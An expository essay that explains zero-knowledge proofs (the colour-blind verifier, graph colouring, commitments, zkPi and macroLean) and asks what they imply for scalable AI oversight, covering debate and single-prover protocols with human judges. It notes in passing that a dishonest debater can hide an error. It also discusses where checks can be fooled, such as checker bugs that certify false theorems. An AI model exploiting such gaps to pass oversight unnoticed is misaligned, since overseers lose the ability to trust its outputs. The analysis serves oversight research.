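# What zero-knowledge proofs imply for oversight meant to build human understanding of AI reasoning

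## Soundness, zero knowledge and what an overseer learns

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure by which one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and it is now a standard tool of cryptography. For example, a user can convince a server that she knows a password without sending it.

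The idea also applies to AI oversight. People increasingly have to accept or reject the work of AI systems that are better at the work than they are, and several proposals for helping them borrow from the same branch of theory. If a check can establish that an answer is right without teaching the checker anything about why, then an oversight scheme could reliably certify answers while its human overseers understood none of them.

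### An answer the overseer could not have produced

According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), Microsoft researchers built an AI tool that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians at diagnosing complex cases. Those physicians must therefore have been right less than half the time. Suppose a hospital buys such a tool and asks a general physician to sign off its diagnoses, so that she can catch the cases where it is wrong. She can't reliably do this by comparing its diagnoses with her own, because when they disagree and one of them is right, it is more often the tool.

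The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is to find ways for weaker overseers to judge or train AI systems whose work they could not produce or fully check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focus on training AI with a limited supply of human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focus on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The physician in the earlier example lacks the skill to check the work. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives an example where oversight is scarce instead. A lawyer could judge any single passage of a long contract drafted by an AI, but reading the whole contract to produce one training label would cost far too much.

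The methods are still mostly designs and experiments. *Comprehension Audits*, from October 2026, reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

### Provers, verifiers and two kinds of error

In the theory behind many of these designs, a powerful but untrusted prover claims that some answer is correct, and a weaker but trusted verifier checks the claim. Chen and colleagues take the prover to be an AI model and the verifier to be a human. In the original theory, the verifier is a fast algorithm whose running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length, while the prover may compute for as long as it likes.

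An ordinary proof can reveal more than the truth of the claim. Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand (2026) give an example in *Verification in ML*, lecture notes from an MIT course. A prover claims that a large number N is the product of two primes, finds the primes and sends them to the verifier, who multiplies them. The two primes are a witness, meaning information that makes a claim easy to check. But the verifier now also knows the factors of N, which were not part of the claim. Vadhan (2007) points out in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* that anyone who holds such a proof can also copy it and convince other people.

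To remove these extras, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff changed what counts as a proof in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). Their verifier asks randomly chosen questions instead of reading a finished text, and accepts a small chance of error.

MIT's *Lecture 11*, a set of slides from the same course, shows how this works with a sheet of paper. Alice claims that the sheet is red on the top half and green on the bottom. Bob is colour-blind and sees a uniform sheet. He takes it out of Alice's sight, tosses a coin, and turns the sheet upside down if the coin lands tails. Then he shows it to her and asks whether he turned it. If she answers incorrectly, he rejects her claim. If she answers correctly, he returns the sheet to its original position and they repeat the process with a new toss. He accepts her claim after k correct answers in a row.

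Two properties make this a proof system. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim, honestly defended, with high probability. Here the probability is 1, because Alice can see which colour is on top and never has to guess. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. If the sheet is red all over, it looks the same either way up, so nothing Alice sees depends on the coin. She is right half the time by luck. The tosses are independent, so her chance of surviving k rounds is

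$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = \frac{1}{2^k}.$$

A cheating prover's chance of passing every round is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and 1 in 1,048,576 after twenty. Greater intelligence would not help her, because she has no information from which to predict the verifier's coin flips. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the verifier in such a system need not trust the prover or know how it works, as long as he can trust his own coin to be random.

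But he needs colour to be Alice's only clue to the sheet's position. If one corner were creased, she could use the crease to tell the position and defend a false claim indefinitely.

One in a million is the chance that a false claim passes. The chance that a claim which passed is false also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. If Bob started out thinking that only one sheet in a thousand has two colours, twenty right answers would bring him to odds of about 1,050 to 1 that this one does, which is strong support but far short of a million to one.

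The general definition requires less than Alice achieves. In Vadhan's version, the verifier must accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. The exact constants hardly matter, because repeating the whole conversation many times and taking the majority verdict shrinks both error probabilities exponentially. Vadhan also distinguishes soundness against every possible prover from a weaker kind that holds only against provers with realistic computing power. Many practical systems provide only the weaker kind.

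Repetition makes an honest but fallible party more likely to be rejected. Suppose Alice tells the truth but misreads the sheet one time in a hundred. She then passes all twenty rounds only about 82% of the time, and Bob wrongly rejects her in the rest. If he forgives a single mistake, her chance rises to about 98%, but a false claim then passes about once in 50,000 attempts instead of once in a million. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) centre their analysis of human reviewers on this tradeoff, in which each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true one another chance to fail.

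Not every check halves the error. In one of their examples, an organiser tests a conference schedule by picking one of its requirements at random and looking for a conflict. If the schedule has 200 requirements and breaks exactly one, a single check catches the fault with probability 1/200, and twenty independent checks still miss it nine times out of ten. The coloured sheet is such a good test because every round has an even chance of exposing a false claim.

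### What Bob could have written by himself

Suppose the sheet really has two colours and Bob keeps notes. His coin comes up heads, tails, tails, heads. Alice says "not turned", "turned", "turned", "not turned". Each of her answers repeats a coin toss that Bob had already seen. He could have made notes of exactly the same kind without Alice, by tossing the coin and writing the matching answer beside each toss.

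The same thing happens in serious mathematics, for example when a prover claims that no relabelling of the points turns one graph (a network of points joined by lines) into another. Testing every relabelling quickly becomes impractical, since twenty points already allow about 2.4 quintillion. In the interactive proof, the verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the graphs really differ, but can only guess if one is a relabelling of the other. Vadhan remarks that when the claim is true, the prover's reply is "a value that [the verifier] already knows".

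Bob's imitation at home is what the theory calls a simulator, an efficient procedure that produces conversations like the real one without access to the prover. A proof is zero-knowledge if a simulator exists. Bob could then work out the same things from notes he made up as from notes of his conversation with Alice, so he learns nothing from the conversation beyond the truth of the claim.

"Like the real one" needs a precise meaning, since both the real conversation and the imitation involve chance. Write View(x) for everything the verifier sees when the claim is x, including his own coin tosses, and S(x) for what the simulator writes. Each is a probability distribution over possible transcripts t. One standard measure of the distance between them is

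$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \bigl|\Pr[\mathrm{View}(x)=t]-\Pr[S(x)=t]\bigr|,$$

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no transcript in common. For Bob it is exactly 0. Over k rounds there are 2^k possible sequences of tosses, each with probability 1/2^k, and in both the real notes and the invented ones the answers always match the tosses.

Cryptographers call this perfect zero knowledge. A looser version, statistical zero knowledge, allows a distance that becomes negligible as the claims get longer. The loosest, computational zero knowledge, requires only that no efficient test can tell the two kinds of transcript apart. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a judge who receives a sample from one of the two sources and must say which. In the computational version, the judge has limited time, and his verdict must be practically useless for identifying the source.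 Under a standard cryptographic assumption, every claim that has an interactive proof also has one that is zero-knowledge in this computational sense.

The definition compares the distributions only when the claim is true. On a sheet that is red all over, the real Alice would get about half her answers wrong, while the simulator would still write perfect scores. Bob's notes therefore cannot convince anyone else, because a colleague who reads twenty right answers cannot tell whether Alice gave them or Bob invented them. Bob himself is confident because he knows that Alice answered before she could have known how the coin fell, which the notes cannot show.

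All this assumes that Bob follows the rules. If he swaps in a different red and green sheet whose position he does not know, he learns from Alice's answer whether its top half matches the top half of the original, which he could not have found out alone. Similarly, in one protocol from Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier is supposed to send numbers built from his own coin tosses, and the prover says which of them are squares in a certain clock-like arithmetic. A cheating verifier could instead send 42 and learn whether it is a square, which nobody knew how to work out quickly.

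A protocol that is zero-knowledge only when the verifier follows the rules is called honest-verifier zero-knowledge. The full definition requires a simulator for every efficient verifier strategy. The MIT slides describe a fix for the two-graph protocol in which, before the prover answers, the verifier must prove in zero knowledge that he made the shuffled graph from one of the two originals. This prevents him from asking about a graph whose origin he does not know.

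### Four things an overseer may want

The physician who signs off diagnoses might want several different things from the tool, and discussions of oversight often run them together.

At the least, she wants the diagnosis to be correct, and soundness addresses only this. She may also want the tool to disclose its reasons, meaning the test results it relied on and the steps from them to the disease. But Zhang and colleagues stress that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting the process that produced the answer. Their own proposal does not require faithfulness. They look for conditions under which a user can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or a supporting argument, without seeing the model's internal workings, and they call this "verifiability without transparency".

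Disclosed reasons may still be useless to the overseer. A complete ten-thousand-page derivation contains every step, but she will never finish reading it. So she may want the reasons to be legible, meaning that she can follow and check them as presented. Legibility depends on the reader as much as on the text, and an argument can be easy to follow but wrong.

Finally, she may want to understand. Understanding here means that after the exchange she can do something alone that she couldn't have done if she had only heard the verdict, such as recognising the same disease in her next patient. How to test for that is a separate problem.

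Correct, disclosed and legible reasons do not guarantee understanding. A verifier who receives the two prime factors of N can check them with one multiplication, but she is no better than before at factoring another number of the same size.

Bob gets less than she does. He has a correct answer, and a false claim would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing his twenty questions. Alice gave no reasons, so he had none to judge as clear or unclear. He still cannot see whether a new sheet has one colour or two.

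## Why a sound check need not reveal any reasons

Two theorems from the 1980s show that the coloured sheet is typical, provided that secure encryption exists. This isn't obvious, because Alice only repeats coin tosses that Bob already knows, and most convincing arguments are nothing like that. For example, a prover who claims that N is the product of two primes seems to need to show the primes.

### Proving that a colouring exists

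Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved the earlier theorem in 1986, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. It covers every claim that has a short witness a program can check quickly, the class computer scientists call NP.

One puzzle is enough to cover the whole class. The task is to paint each point of a graph red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Checking a finished colouring is easy, but finding one can be very hard when the graph is large.

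Suppose the prover has such a colouring and wants to show only that it exists. In each round she swaps the colours at random, for example by turning every red point blue, every blue point green and every green point red. She locks the colour of each point in its own box and puts all the boxes in front of the verifier. He picks one line at random, and she unlocks the two boxes at its ends. If they hold the same colour, he rejects. Otherwise she takes the boxes back and they start a new round with a fresh swap.

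In each round, the verifier sees only two different colours, and the random swap makes each of the six possible ordered pairs equally likely, so he could have drawn such a pair himself. He also cannot piece the colouring together over many rounds, because red in one round is unrelated to red in the next.

If no proper colouring exists, there is a mistake on at least one line, however she fills the boxes. On a graph with m lines he finds it with probability at least 1/m, so her chance of surviving k rounds is at most

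$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}\right)^k.$$

For a graph with 100 lines, 1,400 rounds bring this below one in a million.

Many other claims can be translated into the graph-colouring puzzle. For any claim with a quickly checkable witness, a program can build a graph that has a proper colouring exactly when the claim is true, and can turn the witness into that colouring. So someone who knows the prime factors of N can convert her claim about N into a graph, colour it, and prove that a colouring exists. The verifier builds the same graph from the public claim, so the proof convinces him of her claim without showing him the factors.

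A locked box cannot be sent as a message, so cryptographers replace the boxes with commitments. To commit to a colour, the prover encrypts it using some random digits and sends the result. To open the commitment, she reveals the colour and the digits, and the verifier repeats the encryption to check that it gives the same result. A commitment must be hiding, which means that the verifier cannot tell what the colour is until the prover opens it. It must also be binding, which means that she cannot open it as a different colour.

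With suitable encryption, each sealed message has only one possible content, which the prover cannot change even with unlimited computing power. The check is therefore sound against every possible prover. Its secrecy is weaker, because the content stays hidden only as long as nobody breaks the encryption. Someone who stores the sealed messages and breaks the encryption years later can read the whole colouring.

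### Sealing a whole conversation

Some claims have no obvious short witness. One example is the claim that the first player can force a win in some board game on a very large board. A winning plan needs an answer to every possible reply, so the written plan can grow exponentially with the size of the board. Interactive proofs can still handle many claims of this kind. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) cites a 1992 result by Adi Shamir showing that interactive proofs work for every claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

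*Everything provable is provable in zero-knowledge* (Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, 1990; presented in 1988) extended the 1986 theorem to every claim that has an interactive proof. It showed that if secure encryption exists, each of these claims also has a computational zero-knowledge proof.

The verifier often has to read one reply before he can work out his next question, so the prover can't simply keep the original conversation and lock each reply in a box. The construction therefore starts by changing the questions. As Goldreich and colleagues recount, Goldwasser and Sipser had shown how to rewrite any interactive proof so that the verifier sends only random digits, adding at most two messages. He tosses his coins in the open, and at the end he applies a fixed test to everything both sides have sent.

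This is surprising, because Bob's test fails if Alice can see his coin. The claim that two graphs differ illustrates how it can be done. Suppose each graph has n points and no symmetries, so that relabelling one of them in every possible way gives n! different results. Relabelling both gives 2·n! different results if the graphs differ, but only n! if one is a relabelling of the other, because the two sets of results are then the same.

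The verifier now needs evidence only that the collection is large. He publicly announces a random rule that sorts labelled graphs into 4·n! bins, along with one bin chosen at random. The prover must produce a member of the collection that falls into that bin and the relabelling that shows where it came from. She can do this at least 3/8 of the time if the graphs differ, but no strategy lets her do it more than 1/4 of the time if they don't. By repeating the test enough times, the verifier can tell the two cases apart.

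This open version reveals something, though. The verifier ends up with a relabelled graph that falls into a particular bin, and he might not have found such a graph on his own. In the private version, he got back only a choice he had made himself.

The prover can now seal her replies, because the verifier no longer needs to read them in order to continue. In each round i he sends random digits $r_i$, and she commits to her reply $m_i$ with a sealed message $c_i$. At the end all his coins are on the table and all her replies are in boxes. She then makes one more claim, which is that the boxes contain replies that would have made him accept:

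$$\exists\, m_1,\dots,m_k,\ s_1,\dots,s_k:\quad c_i=\mathrm{Com}(m_i;s_i)\ \text{for every } i,\quad V(x,r_1,m_1,\dots,r_k,m_k)=\text{accept}.$$

Here x is the original claim, V is the verifier's final test, Com is the commitment procedure and the $s_i$ are the random digits the prover used to seal the boxes. This last claim has a short witness, consisting of the contents of the boxes and the digits that open them, so the 1986 theorem applies. The prover turns the claim into a graph and proves in zero knowledge that the graph has a proper colouring, without opening any of the original boxes.

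The proof remains sound because the prover has to fill each box before she sees the next random digits. A false claim can then pass only if the digits happen to favour her, as they could have in the open version, or if the verifier fails to catch a false claim in the colouring proof. The total chance of error is at most the sum of those two chances, and repetition makes each as small as the verifier likes.

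The reasons stay hidden in the boxes, because a simulator can imitate the conversation without knowing them. It tosses coins for the verifier, fills the boxes with zeros and then fakes the colouring proof. To fake the proof, it guesses which line the verifier will pick, puts two different colours at the ends of that line, and starts the round again whenever the guess is wrong. An outsider could tell its output from a real conversation only by seeing into the boxes. A verifier who breaks the rules by choosing his digits carefully learns no more, since he receives only another sealed reply. With physical envelopes instead of encryption, even unlimited computing power would not help him see inside. Ben-Or and colleagues show that the result is then perfect zero knowledge.

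### What the construction needs

The construction assumes that some problem is hard enough to build commitments on. Ordinary encryption relies on the same sort of assumption, so this one is mild by the standards of cryptography.

The general result also requires a verifier who follows a program. The last step turns the verifier's rule for accepting into a claim about a graph, which is possible only if someone can write the rule down. A physician who accepts a diagnosis because it seems right to her has no such rule. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that the general result fails when correctness depends on outside answers such as human judgement. The next section discusses this problem.

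The claim must also be exact, like "These two graphs differ," which is either true or false of the two graphs the verifier has. To prove "This treatment plan is sensible," someone would first have to define a sensible plan, and a zero-knowledge proof would then establish only that the plan meets that definition.

Finally, the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, and the hardest claims may require it. Rewriting the conversation with open coins can add to her work. In the original conversation about two graphs, she only had to recognise which one the verifier had shuffled, but in the open version she has to search an enormous collection for a member in the right bin. An AI system has limited computing power, so the theorem does not guarantee that it could act as the prover for the hardest claims. When a claim has a short witness, a prover who already has it needs only ordinary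 computing power to translate it into a colouring and answer the verifier.

### The inference for oversight

Applied to oversight, the argument runs as follows.

1. An overseer can check some class of claims by an interactive proof that is complete and sound, and a program could carry out her part.
2. Secure encryption exists.
3. By the theorem of Ben-Or and colleagues, the same claims then also have a check that is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.
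4. From a zero-knowledge check, the overseer gains only the truth of the claim and whatever she could then have worked out efficiently on her own.
5. Therefore a check can be complete and sound and still give her none of the reasons that were out of her reach before.

Bob's sheet alone establishes that soundness and completeness do not guarantee disclosure, because one counterexample is enough. The theorem generalizes the point. Given the first two premises, there is no class of claims, however serious, for which seeing the reasons is the only way to be sure. This answers the objection that the sheet is just a trick and that serious claims are different.

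The theorem establishes only that a zero-knowledge check exists alongside the overseer's original one, which may still reveal the reasons. In the simplest sound protocol, the prover sends the witness and the verifier tests it. The verifier then has the entire solution, while an observer who sees only the verdict learns only that the claim is true. Goldreich and colleagues use this protocol to illustrate a subtle point about their definition. When the claim is true, the verdict is trivial to imitate because it is always "accept". But for the hardest problems in NP, nobody could efficiently imitate the witness the verifier receives unless there were a fast way to solve those problems.

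Like this simple protocol, most protocols designed by AI researchers include nothing to hide the reasons. Hammond and Adam-Day compared seven protocols in which neural networks act as provers and verifiers. One was debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Five of the seven are not zero-knowledge. The other two are variants that the researchers designed to be zero-knowledge. Each adds a second verifier to extract as much information as possible from the prover, and a simulator to imitate their conversations. During training, the prover is penalized whenever the imitation differs from the real conversation. In an experiment on graphs of about ten points, heavier penalties tended to produce conversations that were easier to imitate, although the relationship was only rough.

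Hiding reasons therefore takes deliberate work, so a designer needs a motive to do it. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that a company might want to stop customers from copying its model by studying its answers. A laboratory checking its own model doesn't have that motive.

Zero-knowledge proofs also don't imply that a prover can withhold its reasons when the rules require it to reveal them. *Neural Interactive Proofs* describes soundness as a property of the verifier and zero knowledge as a property of the prover, since the prover's messages must give nothing away. But whoever writes the rules can have the verifier reject messages that withhold the reasons.

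*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) describes a test for AI agents that works like this. The prover, under the traditional name of Merlin, must submit exactly one file, and the verifier, Arthur, runs a fixed checking program on it. Depending on the task, the file is one of three things:

- a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, of up to 262,144 bytes
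- a program in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what their code should do and prove that it does so, of up to 1,048,576 bytes
- a log in a format called DRAT, which records the steps showing that a logical formula has no solution, of up to 16,777,216 bytes

For the Lean tasks, Arthur compiles the file, confirms that it proves the stated theorem, and uses Lean to list every axiom the proof depends on. He accepts only if there are none. If Merlin sent a zero-knowledge proof that it had such a file, it would fail, however convincing the proof was, because Arthur has no procedure for accepting one.

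This protocol is as sound as its checking programs, and it always discloses the whole witness. That disclosure may still be of little use to a human reader. A DRAT log of the maximum size would fill more than 5,000 pages at 3,000 characters a page.

### A Lean proof that stays private

The prover can also keep the same kind of Lean file private if the rules allow it. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, which lets someone prove that they have a Lean proof of a theorem without revealing the proof. One use they suggest is showing that a secret program is safe without publishing the safety proof, which could reveal parts of the program.

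Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, a student project at MIT that followed up on zkPi, write the claim in one line:

$$\exists\, p:\ \mathrm{typecheck}(T,p)=\text{true}.$$

T is the public theorem, p is the hidden proof, and typecheck is the program that checks Lean proofs. The conditions from the 1980s theorems all hold, since the verifier's rule is already a program, the claim is exact, and the prover has a short witness. zkPi differs from the textbook construction in some ways. Each of its proofs is a single short message, with no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The proofs are sound only against provers with realistic computing power. They also show that the prover has a proof of T, which is stronger than showing that T is true.

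When Laufer and colleagues tested zkPi with a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, it handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's core library and 14.1% of those in mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. Wang and colleagues point out that zkPi leaves out some features of Lean, and that its designers had to build its version of the checker by hand.

The students avoided both problems with a system called macroLean, which runs an existing Lean checker, almost unchanged, inside software that can produce a zero-knowledge proof of whatever a program does. macroLean covers the full Lean language but is very slow. The students timed it on three elementary theorems.

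| Theorem | Lean checks the open proof | macroLean produces the zero-knowledge proof | Verifier checks the zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple negation implies single negation | 1.2 milliseconds | 909 seconds | 292 milliseconds |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 milliseconds | 1,144 seconds | 274 milliseconds |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 milliseconds | 957 seconds | 276 milliseconds |

The prover takes 15 to 19 minutes to prove facts that Lean confirms almost instantly, and the verifier takes at least a hundred times as long as it would with the open proof. Much of the prover's time goes on a final step that supplies the secrecy and takes no longer for longer proofs. Without that step, the system needed between 12 and 120 seconds. The zero-knowledge proofs are all about 4 kilobytes, whereas the open proof that n + m = m + n is 61 kilobytes, including everything it relies on.

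Wang and colleagues also wrote a small checker for a simplified version of Lean. It produced zero-knowledge proofs in 3 to 67 seconds, but the underlying software crashed on more complicated theorems, and they could not get it to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational.

Secrecy makes bugs in the checking program more dangerous. Wang and colleagues warn that such a bug could let someone produce a valid zero-knowledge proof of a false theorem, and similar bugs turned up in code that Google used in 2026 to vouch for an algorithm it was withholding. If an open proof exploits a bug, a mathematician reading it might notice a step that makes no sense, but when the proof is hidden, the verifier has only the checker to rely on.

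Laufer and colleagues remark that a zkPi proof is short enough that Fermat could have written one in the margin of his notebook. Mathematicians could then have been confident for some 350 years that his last theorem was true, but they would still have had to find a proof themselves.

### Insisting on an ordinary written proof

A traditional mathematical proof has two advantages over a zero-knowledge proof. It is a single text that requires no interaction or prior setup, and if its steps are valid, its claim is certain to be true. Goldreich and Oren showed in 1994 that a zero-knowledge proof needs interaction, unless a trusted party sets things up in advance, and that it always has some chance of error. An overseer might therefore hope to force disclosure by accepting only a complete, error-free proof in one message.

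Ilango (2025), in *Gödel in Cryptography*, avoided most of this obstacle by requiring slightly less secrecy. Zero knowledge requires that a simulator exists, but Ilango requires only that nobody can efficiently use a chosen set of axioms, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, to prove that none exists. He calls proofs that meet this weaker requirement effectively zero-knowledge.

The construction relies on a logical formula, F, that has no solution, although the chosen axioms give no short proof of this. Suppose the prover wants to show that a sudoku has a solution. She sends a proof that either the sudoku or F has a solution, using a special kind of proof that does not reveal whether she wrote it from a solution to the sudoku or to F. Since F has no solution, the sudoku must have one, and the proof is perfectly sound.

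Suppose F did have a solution. Anyone who knew it could write proofs of exactly this kind without being able to solve the sudoku, and would therefore be a simulator. So a short proof that no simulator exists would yield a short proof that F has no solution, and F was chosen so that no such short proof exists.

There is no simulator, but the protection still covers attacks whose success someone can test, such as recovering a hidden solution. Suppose a short argument from the axioms shows that a simulator would rule out some attack, and someone then carries out that attack. Their success would complete a short proof that no simulator exists, but no such short proof is possible. So if a family of puzzles is hard to solve without help, a prover can show that one of them has a solution, and the reader will still find it hard to solve. In Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’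 proofs could transform cryptography*, Ilango describes a system that is insecure but impossible to prove insecure as "basically secure for all practical purposes".

The result depends on three unproved but well-studied assumptions. The most distinctive is, roughly, that no single system of logic has the shortest proofs of everything. Ilango's proofs also lack a protection that the coloured-sheet example had. Bob's notes about the sheet could not convince a colleague, but anyone who receives one of these written proofs can pass it on, and the next reader will have just as much reason to believe it.

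## Whether the result carries over to AI oversight protocols

The zero-knowledge argument assumes that a program could do the overseer's part, but in most AI oversight protocols a person does at least some of the judging. This affects both the resources a check needs and how much it can leave hidden.

### Two provers and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question before a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so the judge could pick the right answer even if she couldn't find it herself. In theory, if both sides argue perfectly, a fast judge can settle the same very wide range of claims as it could in an interactive proof with a single prover.

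That analysis gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest AI system might have needed to search through every possible solution to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed this assumption. In its version, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and still beats an opponent with unlimited computing power.

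In one simple oversight protocol, the first AI system writes out every step of its work, a second system points to a step it says is wrong, and a human judge checks only that step. If the work is right, the judge will find no error whichever step the second system picks. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest second system that has done the same work can find it. Both systems have to predict what the judge would say at each step, because they consult her only at the end. For an AI-drafted contract, she would read a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

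People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let human judgement vary at random. In their example, an AI system reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. When it leaves out a study as badly flawed, it must estimate what share of human raters would agree, such as three quarters. A second system can stop the review at that point, and human raters then look at the study. The first system wins if the share of raters who agree is close enough to its estimate.

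The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K, which measures how far small errors in the individual estimates can shift the final conclusion. If K stays the same, a longer review needs no more ratings. Even when K is 1, though, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings, so the result establishes how the number of ratings grows but is far from a practical method.

In their comparison of protocols, Hammond and Adam-Day list debate as not zero-knowledge. This is easy to see in the three-move version, because the first system writes down all its work in the open. But the judge reads almost none of it. She can certify a contract after ruling on one disputed sentence, without knowing what the rest says.

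Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on two equally capable AI systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful. A dishonest debater can also sometimes hide its error where an honest one cannot find it. Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover and ask why the classical theorems about interactive proofs were not enough.

### A judge nobody can write down

The human judge makes it hard to carry the result over to AI oversight protocols. Theorists model the judge as an oracle, a box that answers questions but that nobody can write out as a program. A theorem relativizes if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Shamir's theorem about the power of interactive proofs does not relativize, so it may not hold for protocols with a human judge.

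Its proof turns a logical formula into a polynomial, for example by replacing "x and y" with x times y, and "not x" with 1 − x. The polynomial agrees with the formula when every input is 0 or 1, but it also has values at other numbers. The verifier catches a lying prover by testing the polynomial at random numbers. Aaronson and Wigderson explain in *Algebrization* that the verifier uses the formula itself only at the end, to compute the polynomial's value at one random point.

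If the formula includes a question for a physician, such as whether a rash looks like measles, the verifier needs the physician's answer at a random point to finish the check. Almost no random point corresponds to a question anyone could ask. Debate avoids this problem because its judge rules only on a real step. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute says that results about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

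No single-prover method can do this for every computation. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that, with an oracle that gives random answers, some computations of t steps have no interactive proof in which the number of questions the verifier asks becomes a vanishing fraction of t. This is true even if the proof only has to be sound against provers with limited computing power.

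For example, suppose a computation takes the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer flips the result. If the prover lies about one answer and the verifier checks 100 of them, he misses the lie nine times out of ten. The answers are random, so he can't infer the rest from the ones he has.

The theorem rules out a general method that would work for every oracle. It doesn't show that every task involving human judgement is this hard to check. A physician's answers, for example, are not random, and we can infer a good deal about her view of one case from her view of another.

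### One prover and a small sample of questions

In work presented at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Chen and colleagues identified two conditions under which a single prover is enough.

Their first condition is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They consider this a natural requirement for human judgement, which is error-prone, so a conclusion that depends on one person's answer to one question does not mean much. A designer can make a task more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

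The simplest of their protocols for robust tasks runs as follows.

1. The prover carries out the task and lists every question that came up, with the person's answer to each. It commits to the list by sending a short code, which lets it reveal any single entry later but change none.
2. It proves that the task comes out as claimed if the answers on the list are right. This is an ordinary claim about a program, so the classical methods work.
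3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the person. If any of her answers differs from the list, he rejects.

If more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le \frac{1}{e^2}\approx 0.14.$$

If the fraction of false judgements is below ε, robustness guarantees that the conclusion is still right. With ε at 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the task involved ten thousand judgements or ten million. Asking about 1,400 questions would bring the chance of missing an error rate of 1% or more below one in a million.

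The second condition is that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The prover encodes its questions as one polynomial and its answers as another, and commits to both. The verifier picks a random point, has the prover reveal the value of each polynomial there, and asks the oracle whether the second value is the correct answer to the first. If any of the prover's answers is wrong, this check fails at almost every point, because two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points. One question to the oracle is therefore nearly always enough to expose the error.

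The table gives the number of questions in each of the four protocols, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The first two protocols accept a false claim with probability at most 1 in 2^σ. The length of the longest chain of questions in which each question depends on the previous answer is d.

| Task or oracle | Sound against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust task, all questions fixed in advance | Any prover | σ/ε |
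| Robust task, later questions depend on earlier answers | Any prover | σd/ε |
| Robust task, later questions depend on earlier answers | Provers with realistic computing power | 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle, any task | Provers with realistic computing power | 1 |

The last row looks best but has little to do with people, because its protocol asks the oracle a single question, at a random point, and assumes that the oracle can answer there. A physician can't, for the same reason that she couldn't help with Shamir's proof, but a program can answer for a database by extending its entries to a polynomial and evaluating it at any point. Chen and colleagues present this case as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn to predict.

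The robust protocols therefore matter more for human judgement, but they are untested. Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough. All four protocols also require the verifier to have an exact description of the task, including how each question arises and how the answers combine. Chen and colleagues list the case where nobody can write such a description as an open problem, and the physician with the diagnostic tool faces that case.

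### What the questions give away

Chen and colleagues set out to make checking take little work and don't try to hide anything from the verifier. Much of the simplest protocol could easily be made secret. The prover can seal its list so that the code reveals nothing about the entries, and it can prove the claim in step 2 in zero knowledge, since that claim concerns only a program. But in step 3 a person has to see real questions from the prover's work.

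The usual definition of zero knowledge misses this leak because it lets the simulator run for any reasonable (polynomial) length of time, and the honest prover here needs no more than that. The simulator could therefore ask the person every question and do the prover's whole job itself, which makes the protocol trivially zero-knowledge. By this standard, a lawyer learns nothing from being told what ten thousand passages contain if she could have read them herself.

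Secrecy becomes a real question when the overseer could do the work but lacks the time, or when the prover has something, such as a treatment plan, that the overseer couldn't find no matter how many questions she asked. In the first case, a fair simulator should be allowed only about as many questions as the overseer gets.

In the first situation, existing theory comes close to an answer. The first two protocols in the table use interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and must reject only if the list is far from any acceptable one. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Proximity*, Berman, Rothblum and Vaikuntanathan (2018) built versions in which, as Berman describes it, the verifier learns nothing beyond a few entries and the fact that the list is close to acceptable. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, these proofs exist for every problem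 that computers can solve very fast in parallel, and the verifier's running time grows roughly as the square root of the list's length.

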